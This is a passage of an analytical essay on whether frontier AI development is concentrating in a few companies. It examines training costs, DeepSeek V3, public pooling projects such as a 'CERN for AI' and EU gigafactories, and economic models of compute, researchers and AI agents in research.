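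The method correctly found no effect when Ahmed and Wahed tested it as if the shock had hit software engineering, or had come in 2009. The losses of the lowest-ranked universities are less certain, because they were not statistically significant under a different university ranking. A negative number means fewer papers than the estimate, but not necessarily fewer than before, since AI conferences grew enormously in these years.

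The bigger problem is that deep learning (training large neural networks) made chips, big datasets and people who knew how to make the networks work scarce at the same time, and technology firms had all three. The comparison shows that the shift to deep learning changed who published. To attribute that change to computing in particular, Ahmed and Wahed rely on a separate analysis of the words in the papers, and they say that it explains the divergence only in part.

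The Brookings article *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* summarises figures that Neil Thompson of MIT and his co-authors published in *Science* in 2023. Industry built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Across 20 standard tests, the leading model came from companies, alone or with universities, 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022. Industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021. Canadian academics' requests to their national computing service for graphics processors have risen to 25 times their 2013 level, and in recent years the service could meet only a fifth of the demand.

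In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) picked out the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time. Universities made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies alone made 16 of the 23 models with over a billion weights released in 2022, and universities alone made one. In papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, teams with industry authors reported using hardware five times as powerful as other teams' hardware.

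The trend has continued. Industry produced over 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The three counts of models all draw on Epoch AI's database, so they are not independent evidence, but the change is so large that a few disputed entries wouldn't reverse it.

These studies show that AI research moved from universities to companies, but they don't show whether it moved to five companies or five hundred. Some of the change is also a matter of taste. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academics often prefer problems that need little compute, and that small improvements in a well-explored area interest companies more than scientists. Many academics have switched to studying models that companies give away, so they still do AI research, but companies choose the models they work on. The number of NeurIPS papers on BERT, a language model that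 Google released in 2018, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021.

### Researchers go where the chips are

The clusters also attract the people who know how to use them. Brookings reports that companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. In the life sciences, the figure stayed between about 30% and 40%. Companies were hiring eight times as many AI professors in the late 2010s as in 2006.

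High salaries partly explain why talent concentrates in leading laboratories, but Korinek and Vipra argue that talent and compute reinforce each other. Ambitious researchers want to work on the best models, so laboratories use access to chips to recruit them. Researchers also want good colleagues, many of whom already work at these laboratories. A new company therefore has to pay extra to hire people away, which raises its costs before it has trained a model. Universities lose people who would have taught the next generation of researchers, which prolongs the shortage of talent.

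Talent can also work against concentration, because a good engineer can find ways to train the same model with fewer chips. In December 2024, a small and unusually skilled team with a modest cluster got close to the leaders, which would not have been possible if compute alone decided the outcome.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek's V3 was roughly as good as the best general-purpose American models on many tests, and the company's technical report gave its training cost as $5.576 million. DeepSeek then used V3 to build its reasoning model R1. On 27 January 2025, a month after the V3 report, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, partly because investors thought a frontier model might now cost only a few million dollars.

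DeepSeek got the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main training run took 2.664 million of those hours. Extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and the final training that turned it into an assistant took 5,000. The company used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules.

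DeepSeek's V3 beat the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, on most tests. Training V3 took less than a tenth of the 30.8 million chip-hours Meta had reported for that model. DeepSeek saved compute by using only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion weights for each token, and by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips can process about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones.

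But the figure left out most of what it costs to run a laboratory. DeepSeek said that it excluded earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, data and the price of the chips, since the calculation assumed that the company rented them. Buying 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $60 million. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Google's "no moat" memo, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this estimate, but almost no university could match even a quarter of that.

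Training DeepSeek's V3 would cost roughly $5.6 million for somebody who could rent the chips and already knew exactly what to do with them. Unlike a collider, the chips can be rented, and a university or a medium-sized firm could find $5.6 million to rent 2,000 of them for two months. But it couldn't easily buy the knowledge of which run to do, which DeepSeek gained from years of experiments on its own machines.

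DeepSeek is an example of diffusion in some senses but not others. It was a newcomer from outside the usual group of American companies, and it gave its weights away, so many more people could run a model of that quality. But it was also a single, well-funded laboratory whose parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 advanced chips before American export controls began in 2022. Similarly, xAI's Grok-2 placed third among laboratories in the user-voted ranking within 17 months of the company's founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that the market is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts".

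Both companies are consistent with fixed-cost economics, which predicts that there will be few leading suppliers but not which ones. DeepSeek is harder to reconcile with the view that the number of chips alone determines capability. Its cluster was much smaller than those of its American rivals, but for a while its models performed nearly as well as theirs.

### The frontier gets dearer and everything behind it gets cheaper

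Much of the argument about DeepSeek confused the cost of training the best model in the world, which has risen nearly every year, with the cost of training a model as good as a given earlier one, which has fallen nearly every year. Readers of the V3 report often compared DeepSeek's cost of matching an earlier model with an American company's spending on training the best one.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a version of this point in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and that the cost of a given level of capability was already falling about fourfold a year, so a much cheaper model was due around then. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip sales to China, but independent estimates of algorithmic progress, combined with falling chip prices, give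 a similar rate.

The table takes Gemini Ultra's $130 million in 2023 as its starting point. It raises the cost of the frontier 3.1-fold a year, the past trend that Korinek and Vipra cite, and cuts the cost of the fixed level fourfold a year. The figures are an illustration and not a record of what anyone spent:

| Year | Best model of that year | Model as good as the best of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
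| 2023 | $130 million | $130 million |
| 2024 | $400 million | $33 million |
| 2025 | $1.2 billion | $8 million |
| 2026 | $3.8 billion | $2 million |

After three years, the frontier costs about 1,900 times as much as the old level. AI seems to be becoming like particle physics if you look only at the middle column, and like ordinary software if you look only at the last. Both columns can be right, and the last one is the reason to expect any given capability to spread.

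Big clusters are still worth owning, since the leading labs can use the cheaper methods too. DeepSeek seems to agree. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and the real problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China.

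## The case for pooling effort in shared institutions

A small laboratory can copy a rival's method or download last year's model, but it can't get a hundred thousand chips that way. Supporters of shared institutions conclude that many parties will have strong AI only if governments, universities or firms pool their money and machines. They mostly accept Korinek and Vipra's account of fixed costs, and think those costs give countries a good reason to cooperate.

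In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) explain that ten countries sharing a model can each pay a tenth of its training cost, plus the cost of running it for their own users. They write for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power that can't keep up with the frontier alone. They estimate that the US has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%.

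Pooling existing computers wouldn't be enough. By Epoch AI's count in October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 H100 chips, less than xAI's Colossus cluster had when it opened in 2024. The American total was 1,079,000, though Epoch's list is incomplete. Abecassis and colleagues accept that members would probably have to invest much more to keep up.

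### Why physicists stay and AI researchers can leave

CERN's member states pooled money and expertise to work at a scale that no single country could have reached, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute. They also govern the shared facility together. Each state has one vote on CERN's council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. A physicist who dislikes the council's decisions can't take the collider elsewhere, so she has to argue for changes within CERN.

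The main product of an AI project is a file. If a dozen universities train a model together and release it, anyone can download it and modify it independently, including people who paid nothing. Programmers call this *forking*, and many regard the freedom to do it as one of the best things about open-source software. But it also gives members less reason to stay in a joint project. Countries stay in CERN mainly because they can't copy its facilities, so a joint AI project has to offer its members something they can't copy either, such as time on a big cluster, the know-how of the people who ran the training, or a say in which languages the model learns. Abecassis and colleagues also suggest data labelled by experts, which is expensive and which companies usually keep private.

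Suppose five laboratories have 10 units of compute each, and each must decide whether to put them into a common model that everyone will get free. A unit that a laboratory keeps for its own projects is worth 1 to it. A unit in the common model is worth 0.4 to each of the five, or 2 in total. What one laboratory gets depends on what the other four do:

| Others who contribute | If it contributes | If it keeps its compute |
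|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 26 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 0 | 4 | 10 |

A laboratory always ends up with 6 more by keeping its compute. This creates a *free-rider problem*, because if all five laboratories keep their compute, each ends up with 10 instead of the 20 it would have had if they had all contributed.

The group can give laboratories a reason to contribute by releasing the model to contributors at once and to everyone else a year later. Suppose the model is worth half as much by then. If the other four contribute, the fifth laboratory gets 20 by joining and 18 by staying out (10 from its own compute and 8 from the old model), so it joins. If only three others contribute, it gets 16 either way, and with fewer than three it does better outside. Delayed release therefore works only if each laboratory trusts nearly all the others to contribute, which is why members would want a binding agreement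 first. It also makes the public wait a year, and shortening the wait would weaken the incentive to contribute.

The example treats every unit as equally useful. If the model needed 40 units to be useful at all, the fourth contributor would have a strong reason to contribute, because the model wouldn't be useful without that share. The fifth contributor would still have no strong reason to do so.

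### Shared models and who supplied the chips

The best-known open projects avoided the free-rider problem because a single donor usually supplied the machines. Volunteers and universities contributed work, which they could divide up as Benkler describes.

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a chat server where volunteers hoped to reproduce GPT-3. They borrowed compute from a Google programme for researchers and later from CoreWeave, a cloud company. In February 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B. It was then the largest openly available model of its type, though it had about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in 2023 and has since put much of its effort into data, testing software and the study of how models learn. Many laboratories use its testing software. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that anyone may legally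 reuse.

BigScience was a year-long workshop that Hugging Face organised with French public research bodies. More than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries took part, and the French government gave them time worth about €3 million on a supercomputer near Paris. The researchers chose and cleaned the data, debated the licence and designed tests, while a small group of engineers ran the training. In July 2022 the project produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that could write in 46 human languages. Training BLOOM took about as much compute as training GPT-3 had two years earlier, and BLOOM was generally no better than GPT-3 in English. The following month, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 with an estimated 50 times as much compute as BLOOM.

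Bad timing also hurt BLOOM. A few weeks after its training began, DeepMind published scaling laws implying that a model with a third of the weights, trained on three times as much text, would have been better for the same compute. BigScience showed that a very large group could build a large model, but its organisers never trained a bigger one.

Two later projects involved fewer people but used much more compute. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL trained Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in Lugano, and published its data, code and weights in September 2025. Apertus matched Meta's year-old Llama 3.1 on tests of basic language understanding but was weaker at mathematics and coding. Two months later Ai2 released Olmo 3, its most capable Olmo model up to then, which came close to the best open-weight models of its size. Ai2 estimated that the main training run cost $2.75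 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. Ai2 had grown with funding from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, but in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million to build open models for science.

| Model | Chips | Training compute, by the 6 × weights × tokens rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | 96 A100s | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| BLOOM (2022) | 384 A100s | 4 × 10²³ FLOP |
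| Apertus 70B (2025) | 4,096 GH200s | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 1,024 H100s | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The largest of these runs grew about 16-fold between BLOOM and Apertus. At its historical rate of 4.1-fold a year, frontier training would have grown about 70-fold in the same three years, so the public projects fell further behind even as they grew. Apertus took roughly six million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at Ai2's rental price. Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate of $480 million for xAI's Grok 4, released the same year.

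### Public computers that researchers share

Most public money pays for machines that many researchers share for separate projects. This lets more people take part in research, but dividing a machine among a thousand projects doesn't produce a frontier model.

In the United States, a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource that would give academics computing time, data and tools. Brookings puts the planned cost at $2.6 billion over six years, about what Amazon expected to invest every five days in 2026. A pilot began in January 2024, using government computers and computing time that companies donated. In 2025 the National Science Foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for a permanent centre to run the programme. That money would pay for coordination but not a large cluster.

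EuroHPC, the joint supercomputing body of the EU and participating countries, has a network of 19 "AI factories" that give start-ups and researchers access to its computers. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places JUPITER, a German system with 24,000 chips, among the ten most powerful in the November 2026 world ranking. But the EU caps the computing investment in a single AI factory at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to *Building CERN for AI* by the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank. When the Center published this in early 2025, OpenAI was already building clusters with more than 100,000 of these chips.

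The European Commission hopes to catch up through *gigafactories*. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that in July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven, with as much as €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the larger sites must start with about twice as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory and later reach four times as many. If the comparison is with JUPITER, four times as many is about 96,000 chips, only about as many as Colossus had in 2024, though newer chips are much faster. An Italian estimate in Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato* puts a gigafactory's power at over 120 megawatts, about an eighth of that of a gigawatt data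 centre.

The public also won't own these machines. As Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains, private partners will pay for construction, and the EU and member states promise to buy computing time afterwards. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, though member states must at least match them. Only €1 billion of EU money is firm, and another €4 billion depends on the next long-term budget. Large foreign cloud companies can be founding customers, so a gigafactory meant to reduce Europe's dependence on these companies might at first depend on them itself.

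EUROPA is the closest Europe has to a shared frontier model. In June 2026 the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion weights, covering all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year (Key4biz, *AI, la strategia Ue per creare un ecosistema digitale “Made in Europa”*). On JUPITER alone, that share would be 600 chips, or 5.3 million chip-hours over the year, and EuroHPC's other machines could add more. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so EUROPA probably has enough for one serious training run, but it may not have enough for the kind of experiments DeepSeek used to decide which run to do.

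### What a "CERN for AI" would be

The idea of pooling AI research in shared institutions predates ChatGPT. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) describes how the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a CERN-sized project that would do ambitious basic research and share its results globally. Two networks of European laboratories, ELLIS and CLAIRE, made related proposals in open letters.

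People now use the name "CERN for AI" for different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts and finds no consistent view of the organisation's form or purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) separates three possible aims: training frontier models, applying AI to public goods such as medicine and clean energy, and research on making AI safe. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier wants an international body to study AI's risks. Such a body would need much less compute than one that tried to match the leading companies, and it might serve people outside those companies well even if it never trained a frontier model.

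The International Center for Future Generations has one of the most detailed plans for a shared institution. It proposes a budget of €30–35 billion over the first three years, funded by the EU, member countries and private partners, with some income from licences and renting out computing power. The founding members would be EU and associated countries plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A board of national representatives would set strategy, companies would only advise, and research directors would have wide freedom to hire and award grants. At least a quarter of the staff and computing budget would go to basic research on reliable AI.

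Openness would depend on how dangerous a model was. The organisation would release its early models. Once models became too dangerous to release, it would license the weights to approved firms. At a still higher level of risk, it would keep the weights and let customers use the model only as a service.

Abecassis and colleagues have a wider group of countries in mind and leave more for the founders to decide. Members would contribute money, computing, data or staff, and might get rights in proportion. The founders could release the models openly, but the memo assumes for illustration that they would license them. In the free-rider example, licensing makes joining worthwhile, but it also means the partnership might never add to the stock of open models.

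The gigafactories are less like CERN than the EU's language suggests. They are rented data centres with no common research programme or jointly owned results. When Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced them in February 2025, she said, "We want to replicate the success of CERN in Geneva", but a Commission spokeswoman quoted in Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* called the reference to CERN symbolic.

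### Whether a joint project could keep up

Critics expect international committees to be too slow for AI. Advocates reply that member states can set the strategy and leave daily decisions to a director, as at the European Space Agency. That would help once the organisation existed, but most of the delay to the EU's AI gigafactories came before anyone had chosen a site. The Commission had hoped to pick the winners by the end of 2025. It later moved the bidding deadline for the larger sites from 12 November to 3 December 2026. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and said that member states had asked for it so they could arrange finance and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension to 30 December.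 Builders would have up to 18 months after signing contracts in 2027, so some sites might not open until late 2028.

Delay is expensive because the cost of the leading training run keeps rising. Abecassis and colleagues assume that it grows 2.4-fold a year, which makes it 14 times as high after three years. On their figures, one run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading cluster about $21 billion. The Center's proposed €30–35 billion could cover costs like these, but the firm EU commitment to gigafactories is €1 billion spread over several sites. Both groups answer that a joint project needn't match the richest companies if it makes better research bets. DeepSeek makes this plausible, although it was one company run by its founder rather than a joint project.

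Pay is another problem. In *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) compared the average salary of an American computer science professor, $113,000, with the $335,000 earned by AI research scientists at companies such as Meta. The best researchers can earn far more. Abecassis and colleagues reply that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and that many might return for good salaries, large computers and a worthwhile mission. But that figure doesn't show how many would move, and citations are a poor measure of who can run a huge training job. The argument is more convincing for researchers already in universities, who typically have access to only one to eight chips.

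Members also want the machine and the jobs in their own country. CERN's founders chose Switzerland partly for its neutrality. Virkkunen said that the Commission had expected four or five gigafactory proposals and got 77, covering 60 locations. Some bidders now avoid choosing one country by splitting the site. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes one bid that would connect data centres in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. As a compromise, both main CERN-for-AI plans would have one or a few core facilities and spread other work among the members. Spreading the work satisfies more governments, but training one model across distant sites is harder than in one building.

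### A successful project could also concentrate capability

A joint project that reached the frontier might replace several competing laboratories with one. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, favours merging frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project, mainly for safety. More people would have a say in how it was run, but there would be fewer independent holders of the best systems.

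Safety concerns make the conflict hard to avoid. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would share the benefits of advanced AI, but raises doubts about whether it could pursue powerful technology while also stopping dangerous systems from spreading. The Center's three stages have the same difficulty, since they become less open as the models improve.

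Abecassis and colleagues reply that withholding a model would be harder for members with different interests, who would have to agree, than for a single government. This seems right for the members, who would all have some control over a system that none could have built alone. But people in other countries would have no vote. If the project only licensed its models, they would still depend on terms set by the owner, which would be a group of governments instead of a company.

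## Whether new ideas in AI depend on large-scale experiments

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" hope that a joint project could keep up with richer companies by choosing better research directions. That depends on whether researchers can identify those directions without a very large cluster. If small machines are enough to find and test good ideas, scattered researchers will continue to contribute to the field even if they never train a frontier model. Otherwise, the companies that own the clusters will also lead in new ideas.

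### Testing a method on small models

Hardly anyone tries a new method for the first time in a training run that costs $100 million. Researchers train a series of small models, each a few times larger than the last, once with the old method and once with the new one. They subtract the part of the error that no amount of training removes and plot the rest against compute. On logarithmic axes the points usually lie close to a straight line, because the remaining error roughly follows a power law:

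remaining error ≈ k × compute^(−b)

Here b is the steepness of the line. The researchers then extend both lines to the size of the run they are planning.

The *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which the new method reduces the compute it takes to match the old one. If the two lines are parallel, the gain is the same at every scale, and a student can measure it as well as a company can. If the new method's line is steeper, the gain grows with the old method's compute, C:

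gain ∝ C^(1 − b_old/b_new)

Suppose b is 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one. The gain then grows about 16-fold when compute rises a millionfold, so a gain of 1.2 on a small model becomes 19 on a very large one. Someone who tested the new method at only one small size might well have dropped it. But b is hard to measure precisely, and if the new method's true figure is 0.09, the gain at the larger scale is less than 6.

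Gains from small experiments can also disappear in larger models. Researchers may have tuned the new method more carefully than the old one, or solved a problem that larger models don't have. Muon's advantage shrank as models grew in the Stanford tests, and its runaway attention scores appeared only in models far larger than the speedrun's.

Mistaken extrapolation can mislead a whole field. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models and much less on more text. DeepMind's scaling laws corrected this advice in 2022. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's test models and partly to his leaving out the weights that represent individual tokens, which make up a large share of a small model.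 The two recipes work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan tested, but their performance diverges at larger sizes.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which algorithms were responsible by undoing a small modern transformer's improvements one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the transformer design itself, made training 7.9 times more efficient than for an LSTM, the main kind of language model before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

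They then trained LSTMs and transformers of between 1.6 million and 29 million weights and compared the lines. The transformer's was steeper. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, gave much larger gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
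| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan's balance of weights and text to DeepMind's | 3.7 |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The transformer and the new balance account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of better chips would bring.

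This weakens the argument from shared ideas. A university falls further behind when the gain from a published method grows with scale, whereas a method that halves everyone's training costs leaves it as far behind as before. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than small ones.

The numbers depend on extrapolating lines that start at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 2023 scale, which is about a million times higher. Few people have tuned large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in steepness is 25% larger or smaller, but the study didn't test better training data, and it stops in 2023.

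*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is hard to reconcile with these results. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of that saving can come from the switch to transformers, the change that matters most in the table. Better training text may explain some of the saving, but it still suggests that researchers have also found large improvements at a modest scale.

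### What it takes to invent a method

A method that helps large clusters most may still take little compute to invent. Google's researchers trained all the models in their 2017 transformer paper on a machine with eight chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that the experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single modern chip could perform in about 28 hours. The transformer already beat the best translation systems of the time at that scale, so its advantage was clear without a large training run.

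Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied whether governments could slow AI progress by capping compute. He listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. Researchers could have developed about half of them on eight H100 chips, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2. Nine took almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic. But a method that takes little computation can still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory needs among many chips, was tested on hardware about as powerful as 50 H100s.

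The growth in the compute needed for new ideas is bad for small groups. The compute used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost none. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the experiments for one such paper would cost about $1.4 million.

Barnett counted only what successful papers reported, so his figures leave out failed attempts, most of the later work to confirm that a method holds up in large models, and anything closed companies have not published. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of compute may use more than they need. Barnett thinks scarcity would push people towards smaller experiments and methods that suit small machines. The best-known methods may favour large clusters partly because the people who chose them had access to them.

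### What OpenAI spent its compute on

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments of various sizes, synthetic data (training text that models generate), basic research and unreleased models.

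Epoch started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, so Epoch assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Epoch estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's training run by multiplying the likely number of chips by the length of the run and a rental price. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip per hour, all within Epoch's ranges, the run would cost about $350 million. All these figures are approximate, and the investor documents partly relied on projections for the last months of 2024.

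Figures from two Chinese companies give some support to the estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) calculate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

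A company that already knows what works could, in principle, skip most of the research and development spending that doesn't go to final training runs. MiniMax spent a higher share on final runs than OpenAI did, which fits that idea, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to settle the question. The figures are more discouraging for anyone who wants to come up with the ideas, since OpenAI spent roughly nine dollars on other research and development for every dollar it spent on final runs. But it isn't clear from the total how big OpenAI's experiments were. A university could match some of the small ones, though it couldn't run thousands of them.

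### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Economists have a standard formula for asking how far one input can replace another. With L for research labour, C for compute and Y for research output, it is

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number *a* sets how much labour counts relative to compute, and ρ sets how easily one replaces the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory minimising its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by about σ%. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

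Take a = 0.5 and C = 1, and add researchers without adding chips. With ρ = −1, the formula becomes Y = 2L/(L + 1), which never quite reaches 2. With ρ = 0.5, it becomes Y = (0.5√L + 0.5)², which has no upper limit:

| Researchers (L) | Output if ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | Output if ρ = 0.5 (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit |

Suppose an open community has 1,000 units of labour and 1 of compute, while a company has 10 units of labour and 100 of compute. If σ is 2, the community produces 266 and the company 43. If σ is 0.5, the community produces 2 and the company 18. These figures overstate the community's output, because they assume that a thousand scattered people work together as well as one well-run laboratory.

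In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages and computing prices changed. They got σ = 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute quite easily.

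They then repeated the calculation with a different measure of compute. A bigger frontier model needs bigger experiments, so they counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run:

experiments = x × research compute / compute of the frontier training run

Here x is how far researchers can extrapolate from a smaller run to a full-size one. If a run at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, x is 1,000. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

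The results point in opposite directions because the price of compute fell while the price of an experiment rose. If the price of a FLOP halves while frontier runs grow tenfold, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much. Over the years that Whitfill and Wu studied, companies moved a growing share of their spending from wages to compute. When compute is measured in FLOP, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as they would if it could replace staff. But the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a larger share on experiments, which suggests that staff couldn't replace them.

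Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were right, adding the size of the frontier run to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, and it did. The second seems closer to how laboratories work. But they didn't know how much compute went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The data also cover only four companies, so the study can't settle the question.

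The value of x may matter more to small groups than the value of σ. A university with a thousandth of a frontier run's compute can do one useful experiment if x is 1,000, but has only a hundredth of the compute it needs for one if x is 10. Better ways to extrapolate from small experiments would therefore help scattered researchers, who can also work on developing them.

### When chips do the research

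Until recently L meant people, and the open community had plenty of them. AI agents change this because a company can use some of its chips to do research work:

L = people + (compute for running agents / compute per agent)

In the earlier example, suppose agents running on one unit of compute can do the work of 20 units of human labour. The company uses 50 of its 100 units of compute for agents and the other 50 for experiments, which raises its labour to 1,010 units. If σ is 2, its output rises from 43 to 377 and overtakes the community's 266. The community can't add many agents because it has only one unit of compute. Automation could therefore remove the community's advantage even where having more people matters most.

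People still matter as long as agents can't do everything. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most that L human researchers could achieve with unlimited compute if agents can do a share α of research tasks:

maximum output = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

In this formula σ is below 1 and measures how well more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If σ is 0.5, automating half of the tasks raises the maximum fourfold, and automating 90% raises it a hundredfold. A group with twice as many people still has twice the maximum, but only if it can get the compute.

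OpenAI's own figures suggest that agents already do a lot of the work in its research organisation. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices outsiders pay, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was only a tiny part of what agents did.

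The same report has some evidence that OpenAI is short of chips. In August the company restricted work on its new model, Astra, for security reasons, and the chips assigned to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used about 85% of the freed chips for experiments on other models, so they apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

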